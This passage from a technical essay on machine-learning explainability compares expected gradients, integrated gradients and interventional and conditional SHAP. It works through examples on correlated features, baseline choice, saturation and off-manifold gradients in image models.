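| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| all four pairs, equally likely | 1/4 | 3/4 | (3/8, 3/8) |

The software draws each baseline as a complete example, without shuffling its features, so features that go together in the data also go together in the baseline. Dependence is lost only between the features taken from x and those taken from the baseline.

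Independence guarantees that the two versions agree on every model, but they can agree on a particular model without it. For example, on the original twin data, conditional SHAP also gives (1/4, 1/4) for the product.

### Directions the data never take

Now add a term to the first model:

g = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0 on all the data, so g makes the same predictions as x₁ for any c. The gradient of g is (1 + c, −c) everywhere. The baseline (0, 0) therefore gives (1 + c, −c), the baseline (1, 1) gives (0, 0), and expected gradients averages the two to get ((1 + c)/2, −c/2).

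| c | Model | Expected gradients | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| −1 | x₂ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| −1/2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 9 | 10x₁ − 9x₂ | (5, −4.5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Every row sums to 1/2, so a completeness check passes for all four models. Interventional SHAP gives the same numbers as expected gradients because g is linear.

Critics of interventional SHAP usually object to its hybrid inputs. For g, it has to run the model on (1, 0), a pair that never occurs, where the score is 1 + c. Expected gradients uses only points of the form (α, α). On this line, the score doesn't depend on c, and its slope is (1 + c) − c = 1. The attributions still depend on c, because the partial derivative for x₁ measures how the score changes when x₁ moves off the line while x₂ stays fixed. So even if the path contains only realistic inputs,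 the attributions can depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If d hidden variables generate n features with almost no noise, the data satisfy n − d equations like x₁ − x₂ = 0. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side of these equations to a model leaves its predictions on the data unchanged, so the data determine the model's slope in only d of the n directions.

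The prediction error is the same for every c, so something else about the training must determine c in a trained model. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the coefficients, would minimize (1 + c)² + c². The minimum is at c = −1/2, where expected gradients happens to agree with conditional SHAP. This agreement is not guaranteed in a deep network.

### The case for explaining what the function uses

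Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is the right target, and that the SHAP paper's approximation was therefore better than its definition. Their argument relies on the causal meaning of "interventional", in which someone sets some of the program's inputs and the others vary as usual. Weight and body mass index depend on each other in the world, but the program accepts any weight with any index. The only causal fact we need to find an entry's effect on the output is therefore that the program's inputs cause its output, and we don't need to know what causes what in the world.

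They conclude from this that nobody should "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. The R package shapr does that, and its documentation describes the results as more accurate approximations of the true Shapley values. Each position is consistent with its own definition of the values being estimated.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, with simulated Gaussian data and with measurements from smartphones. They took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution, and interventional SHAP had smaller errors than conditional SHAP. But for a linear model this "correct" attribution is the interventional SHAP value, so the experiments show how far the two versions diverge on such data, not which one is right.

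Sundararajan and Najmi's objection to conditional SHAP is stronger. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten measurements. Conditional SHAP, computed by matching patients in the training data, gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected attribute such as sex could mistake a nonzero attribution like these for a violation.

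They also found that the results are fragile. When each of a patient's feature values is unique in the data, any single value identifies that patient. The first feature in the order then gets the whole difference in score, so averaging over orders gives all features equal attributions, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this. One can instead count patients as matching when their values are close, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be. This fragility can fairly be blamed on one crude estimator rather than on the definition of conditional SHAP. But even with perfect estimates, unused features would still get nonzero attributions, as the example of the twins shows.

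### The case for respecting the data

Frye and colleagues start from models like g. They think two models that behave identically on all data should get the same explanation. Conditional SHAP ensures this because it uses only the models' behaviour on the data.

They consider this a practical problem, since it lets a developer hide what a model depends on. They trained a network on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Then they trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex was flipped. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its average interventional SHAP value for sex was zero, while the two networks had similar conditional values.

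The high agreement alone doesn't prove that a bias survived, because the networks would also agree on most people if the first one had relied on sex only a little. The zero attribution for sex correctly shows that changing that entry no longer changes the output, but it doesn't show whether other entries now stand in for sex. Someone who wants to know that could also compare the predictions for men and women, without any attributions.

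In another experiment, Frye and colleagues tested the explanations against a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of them, all features are noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are centred on the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if the first five features didn't get the five largest attributions. With interventional SHAP, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while far fewer were wrong with conditional SHAP.

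The errors arise because a hybrid of two ordinary points can have some features near 0 and others near 1, so the detector flags it as an outlier although neither point is one. The hybrids therefore create the kind of anomaly that the explanation is supposed to locate. This is good evidence against interventional SHAP for models that detect broken correlations. The evidence applies only indirectly to expected gradients, because the detector is an isolation forest, which is made of decision trees and has no useful gradient. Frye and colleagues also used the formulas that had generated the data to sample from the conditional distributions, which nobody can do with real data.

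### What the function uses, or what the features tell

Frye and colleagues show that as a model's output approaches the true probability of a label, the v(S) of conditional SHAP approaches the probability of the label given the features in S. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that uses ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the original forest.

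Frye and colleagues see this as a strength because the explanation identifies the features that carry information about the label. But it also means that two perfectly accurate models get the same conditional explanation even if one uses only x₁ and the other only x₂, so conditional SHAP can't be used to tell them apart.

Conditional and interventional SHAP can give very different attributions, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi's appendix shows. The model is f = 100x₁ + x₂, and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability 1/3. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ an attribution of 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), although raising x₂ raises the score. Interventional SHAP gives −2/3 and 1/3, in line with the coefficient of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi count the conditional result as a failure. But x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1, so learning that x₂ is 0 raises the expected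 score from 67.3 to 100. A large positive attribution at (1, 0) is therefore reasonable if it is meant to measure the information x₂ provides about the output.

Interventional SHAP measures how the function uses each input, while conditional SHAP measures how informative each feature is about the function's output. Chen and colleagues conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. An engineer who worries about a broken sensor needs interventional SHAP. If x₂ reads 0 while x₁ stays at 1, the model 10x₁ − 9x₂ outputs 10 instead of 1, so its strange-looking attributions of 5 and −4.5 are a useful warning. A scientist who uses a model to learn which measurements are informative about a disease needs conditional SHAP, because it is an accident of training which of two equivalent measurements the network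 uses.

Other definitions lie between interventional and conditional SHAP. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) intervenes on the features in the world instead of on the program's inputs. For a linear model of two features, the result equals interventional SHAP if a common cause makes the features move together, and conditional SHAP if each feature influences the other. For the twins with f = x₁, the attributions are (1/2, 0) if x₁ causes x₂, and (1/4, 1/4) if x₂ causes x₁. The data are the same in both cases, so the user needs another source to know which feature causes the other.

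*RelShap* (2026) covers pairs of features where the first determines the second but not the reverse, as a person's age determines their age group. For a linear model, it moves half of the second feature's interventional attribution to the first.

Conditional SHAP also has a practical drawback. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distributions are usually unknown, so one must estimate them. Frye and colleagues do this by training a second network to predict the first one's output from a subset of the features. On the drug survey, the second network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the best possible 0.0436 and well below the 0.0634 from averaging over hybrid inputs. But this survey has only ten yes-or-no features, and for larger datasets nobody knows the best possible error. According to *Semiparametric Inference for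 Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two software packages that estimate conditional importances still don't supply confidence intervals with established guarantees.

Researchers also haven't settled on one version. The paper on tabular foundation models calls the conditional version standard, while the one on semiparametric inference reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for decision trees, use the interventional version by default. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to report which version they used, and the term "SHAP values" can refer to either one.

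### A test on time series

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), tests a model like g on several attribution methods. The models forecast the next value of a series from an earlier value x₁ and a later value x₂. In one setup, x₂ is always δ times x₁, for a constant δ, and the forecast is

βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

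The bracket is 0 on all the data, so the forecast always equals βx₂. The preprint therefore counts x₁ as irrelevant and requires an attribution of 0. Two simpler models, one that ignores x₁ and one that uses it, serve as controls on data where x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise. The table lists the score of x₁ over the whole dataset.

| Method | βx₂ (should be 0) | βx₂ + γx₁ (should be above 0) | βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) (should be 0) |
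|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All the gradient methods pass both controls. They fail on the third model because its derivative with respect to x₁ is −γδ even at points where the bracket is 0. Expected gradients wasn't tested, but it must fail too, because it gives x₁ an attribution of −γδ times the distance of x₁ from its mean.

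FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a sample from a learned conditional distribution, and Dynamask replaces it with a smoothed version of the series. These methods correctly give x₁ a score of 0 on the third model, but they also give it a score at or near 0 on the model that uses it. A method that scored every feature near 0 would also avoid false alarms, so their zeros in the last column are weak evidence that they work.

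When the model is a multiple of x₂ and the values of x₁ and x₂ are correlated, conditional SHAP gives x₁ credit, but interventional SHAP gives it exactly 0. The preprint also claims that both versions credit x₁ in this case, although its own score for KernelSHAP in the first control is 0.00.

Its definition of irrelevance also causes a problem, because it requires an attribution of 0 for any input that adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. When x₂ is exactly δx₁, either input alone determines the forecast, so both must get 0 even though the forecast varies from case to case. With perfectly dependent features, no method can meet this requirement and also satisfy completeness.

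## What does the choice of baselines commit an explanation to?

Expected gradients divides the difference f(x) − E f(x′) among the features. The background distribution D determines the second term, so changing D changes what the attributions explain, even if the model and the input stay the same.

Suppose a linear model computes a logit for diabetes from a patient's blood sugar s (in mmol/L) and body mass index b:

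f = 0.5s + 0.1b − 7

A patient with a blood sugar of 8 and an index of 25 gets a score of −0.5. Here is that score explained with three backgrounds:

| Background | Mean s | Mean b | Average score | Attribution of s | Attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference, all zeros | 0 | 0 | −7 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| The whole training set | 6 | 27 | −1.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only patients with diabetes | 10 | 31 | 1.1 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

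This patient's blood sugar raises the score compared with the training set as a whole and lowers it compared with diabetics, and both statements are true. The first row compares the patient with someone whose blood sugar and weight are both zero, a comparison nobody is likely to want.

Comparisons between patients depend less on the choice of background. A patient with a blood sugar of 9 has a blood sugar attribution 0.5 higher than this patient's in every row, because changing the background for a linear model shifts all patients' attributions for a feature by the same amount.

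*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) discusses the credit-loss forecasts that US banks make for capital planning and accounting. If the May forecast is higher than the February one, risk managers want to divide the increase among the inputs that changed. Expected gradients does this only if every baseline is the February input, which makes it integrated gradients with random sampling. With a broader set of reference runs, the attributions sum instead to the May forecast minus the average reference forecast.

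For example, say the forecast loss is 10 times the unemployment rate, and the rate rose from 4% in February to 5% in May. The increase in unemployment added 10 to the forecast. But if the reference runs have an average rate of 6%, unemployment gets an attribution of −10. Mei and Lin report no experiments, but their result doesn't need any because they derive it from the formula.

### Does averaging remove the blind spot?

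With a single baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value gets no attribution, like the fur of the black cat when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this on Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. The paper also describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no share of the patient's high risk score.

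Some of this is intended, since an absent feature should get no credit. But a black pixel isn't an absent feature, and neither is a blood sugar of 0.

Sturmfels and colleagues present averaging over many baselines as a way to avoid this colour-blindness. For a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, however, expected gradients gives

EGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the mean of feature i in the background. The blind spot has moved from black to the mean. For a pixel with coefficient 2 and a mean brightness of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, black now gets −0.9 and white gets 1.1, but a pixel of average grey gets 0.

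If the model isn't linear, the zero can lie elsewhere, and there may be more than one. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, works with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

where both features have a standard normal distribution. The function is additive, so his Shapley values are also the expected gradients. The attribution of x₂ is x₂ minus its mean, which is 0 at the mean as before. The attribution of x₁ is (x₁ − 1)² minus the average of that square, which is 2. It is therefore −1 at the mean, x₁ = 0, and vanishes at about −0.41 and 2.41.

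If features interact, the value at which one feature receives zero attribution also depends on the values of the others. Take the function x₁x₂, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as equally likely baselines. The first feature receives zero attribution at x₁ = 2/3 when x₂ = 1, and at x₁ = 1 when x₂ = 0.

Averaging over baselines means that black pixels no longer get an attribution of 0 automatically, but it also makes a 0 harder to interpret. A user who chose a black baseline knows that the map can't highlight black pixels. When the baselines come from a background distribution and the network is deep, an attribution of 0 may mean that the network ignores the feature, or that the feature's contribution happens to equal its average over the background.

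Averaging over baselines doesn't help if a feature never varies. In MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image. If the baselines come from MNIST, a black corner pixel gets an attribution of 0 whatever the network does with it.

### The usual baselines and their faults

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss most of the baselines in this table. The mean image is another common choice.

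| Baseline | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Black image (all zeros) | black pixels get 0 |
| Mean image | its score can differ from the average score |
| Image at maximum distance from the input | it contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred copy of the input | pixels that resemble their neighbours get little |
| Uniform noise | pixels that happen to match the noise get 0 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | same as uniform noise, and averaging cancels the effect of slopes |
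| Training images | the user must still choose D, and the estimate needs more draws |

The maximum-distance image sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is further from its value in the input. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then never small, so no pixel is in a blind spot. But two almost identical greys, 0.49 and 0.51, get opposite baselines. The result is a crude negative of the photograph, which is a poor representation of a lack of information.

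Blurring leaves an even surface almost unchanged, so with a blurred baseline a clear sky or the middle of a dark wing gets attributions close to 0, while edges stand out. A single image of random noise has blind spots scattered at random, which averaging over many noise images removes. The noise pixels are also drawn independently, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

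The Gaussian baseline is the oddest of the group because it gives every feature of a linear model an attribution of 0. Yet the maps Sturmfels and colleagues made with it look reasonable, possibly because the maps show absolute values from 500 draws. The remaining sampling error is largest where the gradient is large, so even a map of pure error would look something like a map of gradients.

Sturmfels and colleagues also compared the baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or with blurred values, and counted a baseline as better if the model's score fell faster. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test used blurring, which suggests that a baseline's result depends partly on how closely it resembles the replacement. When they removed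 a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random maps. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

Judging by eye is no more reliable, because background that looks irrelevant to a person can matter to a network. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant image background, which may well be true. However, Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on digits whose top left corner encodes the class as a shade of grey. The network was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner, which they confirmed by removing the corner. Expected gradients correctly highlighted it, whereas a simple edge detector produced a more convincing picture of the digit.

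### Missing information, or always zero?

Many researchers want the baseline to represent missing information, because the Shapley value requires a way for features to be absent. For them, a good baseline contains no evidence for or against the prediction. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to medicine, where an all-zero input often has no sensible meaning, and argue for medically meaningful baselines.

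But the network processes a blurred or black patch as image content, not as missing information. Different types of baseline therefore model missingness differently and produce different maps, as *BEE Metric-Adapted Explanations via Baseline Exploration-Exploitation* points out, and the rule doesn't determine which type is right. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* looks for a baseline for each input by locally "unlearning" it. This avoids a fixed colour, but attributions for two images then no longer refer to a common standard.

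Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue the opposite, that the input baseline should always be zero. They argue that every explanation has a baseline, stated or not, just as the speed of a car is implicitly relative to the ground. They say that people describe an image relative to black, and that both people and models rely on pixel values, which start at 0. They also consider starting from a neutral output, but think it is almost impossible to find an input that produces a given output. They therefore recommend feeding in a black image and using the model's output as the reference. For an object detector, this output can include boxes and class scores, even though the image is empty.

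Zero is a poor natural baseline because its meaning depends on how a programmer coded the pixels. Many image networks take inputs with the mean colour subtracted, so an all-zero input is a uniform grey. If the code measured darkness instead of brightness, zero would be white, and the explanation would give no credit to white pixels instead of black ones, even though every prediction stayed the same. Cui and Fan are right that an explanation without a stated baseline is incomplete. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to report their baselines, without requiring any particular one.

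### References with an average score

Hentschel's proposal avoids the search that Cui and Fan consider almost impossible by picking suitable inputs from the training data instead of constructing them. It keeps only the training examples whose scores are close to the model's average score, f₀, and then adjusts the selection until its average score is as close to f₀ as possible. Hentschel calls such a background prediction-neutral. The July 2026 paper concerns Shapley values, and a companion paper applies the same principle to integrated gradients.

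The rule exists because users usually want to know why the model gave this score rather than its average score. The attributions should then sum to f(x) − f₀, and each reference should be an input that receives the average score. The mean input may not receive that score. In Hentschel's example, the mean input (0, 0) scores 1, while the average score is 2.

But the whole training set also has an average score of f₀, so the sum alone can't justify the selection. What changes is how the attributions divide that sum. For the input (0, 0), the formula and Hentschel's reported averages give:

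| Background | Average score | Attributions of (0, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input, (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole distribution | 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| One constructed input with a score of 2 | 2 | (0.62, −1.62) | −1 |
| 101 observed inputs with scores near 2 | 2 | (−0.44, −0.56) | −1 |

The last three rows have the same sum but divide it in completely different ways. Hentschel rejects the single constructed input because it lies far from most of the data, so its attributions reflect an arbitrary location.

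Hentschel's own selection has a similar but milder side effect. Inputs near the mean have scores below 2 unless x₂ is fairly high, so the selected references have an average x₂ of about 0.56 instead of 0. An input with an ordinary x₂ then gets a negative attribution for it. Hentschel regards this as part of what a neutral comparison should show, but a user who expects an average value to get roughly 0 will find it misleading.

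The selection also needs enough examples near the average score. Hentschel tested it on small images of handwritten digits, using the scores for all ten classes at once. The distance between a background's average scores and the average over the data was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for his selection. With 1,000 classes, there may be hardly any photographs whose scores are all close to average, and he acknowledges that problems with very many classes may need further simplification.

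### Baselines that imitate coalitions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, choose baselines to bring integrated gradients closer to the Shapley value. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a player. It keeps a random group of patches from the input, replaces the others with default values, and uses the result as a baseline. It repeats this with groups of different sizes, computes integrated gradients from each baseline to the input, and averages the results.

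The reason is that the Shapley value depends on these hybrids, which ordinary integrated gradients skips. Liu and colleagues also argue that any single baseline is arbitrary. Their example is

f(x) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6

which is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so there are three equally neutral baselines. The example is weaker than it looks. With only one feature, completeness forces all three baselines to give the same attribution, which for x = 4 is 6. The choice between neutral baselines matters only with several features, as in Hentschel's table.

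They report that the method closely mirrored the distribution of Shapley values in a simulated maze and did better than other baselines on image tasks, but they acknowledge that it only approximates the Shapley value. Integrated gradients from a hybrid to the full input divides the effect of all the missing patches among them, whereas the Shapley formula measures the effect of adding one patch at a time. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with default values of 0, the method gives (0.58, 0.42), exactly halfway between integrated gradients (0.67, 0.33) and the Shapley value (0.5, 0.5).

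The sampling scheme in the paper introduces another error. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every group size, but the printed algorithm draws size k with a probability proportional to k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!. This is the weight of a single group of that size, and the algorithm doesn't multiply it by the number of such groups. With ten patches, 86% of the baselines keep either no patches or nine, when only 20% should. Liu and colleagues describe the sampling as unbiased, but the algorithm as printed is biased.

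### How large should the background be?

A small background may differ from the population it represents, and more draws don't correct for this. For a linear model and a random sample of B references, the resulting error in attribution i has a standard deviation of

|wᵢ| × sᵢ/√B

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the feature. In the diabetes example, suppose blood sugar has a standard deviation of 2. With 100 references, the error is typically 0.1, compared with an attribution of 1. With 10 references it is 0.32. The error shifts every patient's attribution in the same direction, so it won't show up when a user compares patients.

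Hentschel measured the effect on the digits by drawing 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each. From one background to another, the attributions changed by about 10% of their typical size, and about 92% of the ten most important pixels stayed the same. These are Shapley values for a small network and 64-pixel images, so the figures may be quite different for photographs.

His own selection doesn't vary once the model and the training data are fixed, but neither does a black image, so this stability isn't evidence that a background is good. Expected gradients also has less need for a small background than other SHAP methods, because each draw uses one baseline and the amount of computation depends on K rather than B. If the training data fit in memory, a user can draw from all of them without computing any more gradients.

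### Logits or probabilities?

The user must also choose which output to explain. Most studies use the logit of one class, but a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose two classes have the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₂. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the attributions for the first logit are (1, 1). But x₂ raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Hentschel therefore subtracts the average logit of all classes from each logit before explaining it. The first class then has the score x₁/2, and the attributions are (1/2, 0).

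Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes how much each baseline contributes to the explanation. For example, if the logit is x₁ + x₂, the input (2, 2) has a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The background consists of two baselines, (−12, 2) with a logit of −10 and (2, −4) with a logit of −2. The first differs from the input only in x₁, and the second only in x₂.

| Output explained | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
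|---|---|---|
| Logit | 7 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.43 |

On the logit scale, the extreme baseline dominates the average, and x₁ gets more than twice as much attribution as x₂. On the probability scale, the two baselines contribute almost equally, since 0.98 is not much further from 0.00005 than from 0.12. With a single baseline and a linear logit, the features' shares would be the same on both scales, so the choice of output matters here because of the averaging over baselines.

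## Why do the assumptions fail for deep image models?

A standard image classifier takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 features. Its score is far from linear between two photographs, and its features depend strongly on each other. Noise and sampling error also behave differently with this many features than in the two-feature examples.

### The score is flat on most of the path

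*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of an integrated gradients map comes from parts of the path where the score hardly changes. For each photograph, it splits the integral at α*, the first point on the path where the score has made 90% of its rise from baseline to input. By completeness, the attributions from the steep part before α* sum to 90% of that rise, and those from the flat part after it sum to the other 10%.

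They did this for three convolutional networks and 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The baseline was an all-zero input, which is a uniform grey after normalisation.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Absolute attributions, flat part relative to steep part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Similarity of the full map to the steep part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
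| Similarity of the full map to the flat part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. In Inception-v3, the flat part of the path accounts for a tenth of the difference in score but has 2.5 times as much absolute attribution as the steep part. If the path is split at 99% of the rise instead, the flat part still has 1.6 times as much.

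Attributions can be large where the score is flat because completeness only fixes their sum. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 4x₁) + 3(x₂ − x₁)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both features equal α on the path, so the second term is always 0, and the score reaches 1 at α = 1/4 and stays there. The steep quarter contributes (0.25, 0.75) to the attributions. On the flat stretch the gradient is (−3, 3), which contributes (−2.25, 2.25). The result is (−2, 3), and most of it comes from the part where nothing happens to the score.

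Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, argue that gradients from flat stretches of the path aren't important to the model's decision, but flatness alone doesn't show this. With x₁ − x₂ and the same two endpoints, the score is 0 along the whole path, yet the attributions (1, −1) are right because the features cancel. A stability test by Miglani and colleagues gives better evidence. They changed each photograph slightly and recorded the largest relative change in the map. For Inception-v3 it was 0.67 for the flat part and 0.53 for the steep part. The flat part was also less stable in the other two networks, so it is noisier, though not pure noise.

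Later papers describe the same pattern, mostly through single examples. In an example from Walker and colleagues, the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that noisy gradients accumulate along the whole path when VGG16 is given a photograph of a water tower. It attributes the noise to the straight path, which fades in fine texture at the same rate as large shapes. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) still lists the early rise and long plateau among the main problems of integrated gradients.

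Expected gradients draws α uniformly, so 72% of its draws would land on the flat stretch from 0.28 to 1 if every line looked like the average one for Inception-v3. Lines that start from photographs may look different, and Miglani and colleagues leave the effect of the baseline to future work. Moving the baseline towards the input puts more weight on the flat stretch. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that drawing baselines from the line itself is equivalent to giving each gradient a weight that never falls as α rises. If the baselines are drawn uniformly, the weight is α, and the flat stretch gets 92% of the total.

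Explaining the probability p instead of the logit sometimes helps. If we ignore the other classes' logits, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a plateau at that height has almost no influence on the attributions. A plateau at p = 0.5 keeps its influence, because the factor reaches its maximum of 0.25 there.

Saturation also makes expected gradients differ from interventional SHAP. Suppose the score is min(1, 3x₁ + x₂), with the same baseline and input as before. Either feature alone is enough for the full score, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients gives (3/4, 1/4) because it splits the credit in proportion to the slopes before the score levels off. Photographs usually contain more evidence than a classifier needs, so such redundancy should be common. It is hard to establish how large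 the gap is for individual pixels, since exact Shapley values for 150,528 features are infeasible to compute.

### Vision transformers

All of these measurements are on convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and mixes information between them using attention weights that it computes from the image. No equivalent of the table above seems to have been published for transformers, but several papers report that transformers' input gradients are noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) calls this a common problem of vision transformers that language models don't share.

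Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace it to the weights that depend on the input. They write each layer as a matrix times the input, plus a constant, where the matrix itself changes with the input. By the product rule, the derivative then has two parts, the matrix and the effect of changing the matrix. With a single number in place of the matrix, a layer might compute

f(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)) × x

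Near x = 1, the multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, while the derivative swings between about −9 and 11, almost entirely because of the second part. Wróbel and colleagues discard this part, which they regard as instability. But the completeness proof for integrated gradients depends on the whole derivative, including this part.

They also describe grid-like patterns that come from the patches and from attention. *LibraGrad* (2024) argues that the core problem is an imbalance in how gradients flow back through the layers, rather than attention. Its correction also improves the maps of MLP-Mixer, a patch-based network without attention, which supports that view. Whichever explanation is right, a method that averages gradients over a path includes the affected gradients from every point it samples.

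### No photograph changes in one pixel

The pixels in a photograph depend on each other, so drawing each one separately from its own distribution produces coloured static.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Raising one pixel by 1 and leaving the other alone changes their sum by half of its standard deviation, which is ordinary, but changes their difference by 3.2 standard deviations. The partial derivative for a pixel measures the effect of an infinitesimal change of this kind, so it mixes the network's response to brightness, which the training examples constrain well, with its response to a contrast that rarely appears in them. The twin features were an extreme case of the same problem.

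Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured how much networks react to unrealistic changes. They used CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, and several versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. At each photograph, they separated the directions in which it can change and stay realistic from the perpendicular directions. Networks with little or no training for robustness reacted more strongly to random changes off the manifold than to those along it.

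They also prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, two shares are equal:

1. the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length
2. the average squared change in score from the off-manifold part of the noise, as a share of the average squared change from all of it

The share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold is large because most of the input's dimensions are off the manifold. Suppose the manifold has 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, and a network reacts equally strongly to small random changes of the same length along the manifold and off it. Then the other 2,972 dimensions account for about 97% of the gradient's squared length. This share is even higher if the network reacts more strongly to changes off the manifold.

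Robust training first made the networks less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while their sensitivity to realistic changes stayed about the same. At an intermediate strength of regularisation, the networks were still accurate, and their gradients looked much more like the objects in the photographs. With more regularisation, the networks also became less sensitive to realistic changes, and their accuracy fell sharply. Two accurate networks can therefore have very different gradient maps because they respond differently to unrealistic images.

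This is good evidence about the source of noisy gradients, but the autoencoder only approximates the manifold, and the direct comparison covers one architecture on very small images. On ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues checked how the gradients of robust networks look and found the same increase in resemblance. The off-manifold slopes are also real properties of the network. They matter for understanding how it handles corrupted images, but are less useful for explaining why it recognised an ordinary one.

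### Halfway between two photographs

When the baseline is a photograph, the point at α = 1/2 is the average of two photographs, which looks like a double exposure. Half of all draws have α between 0.25 and 0.75, where each photograph makes up at least a quarter of the blend. A path from a black baseline passes through dimmed copies of the image, which are closer to what a camera might record.

Ordinary training doesn't constrain the score a network gives to a blend of two photographs, because the loss is computed only on photographs and slightly altered versions of them. As a photo of a dog fades in over a photo of a street, the network's filters respond to the outlines of both, each at reduced contrast, and to edges where the two cross. Even if the network classifies photographs very accurately, the dog's score could still rise gradually, jump when the dog's outlines become stronger than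 the street's, or dip while the blend resembles a third class.

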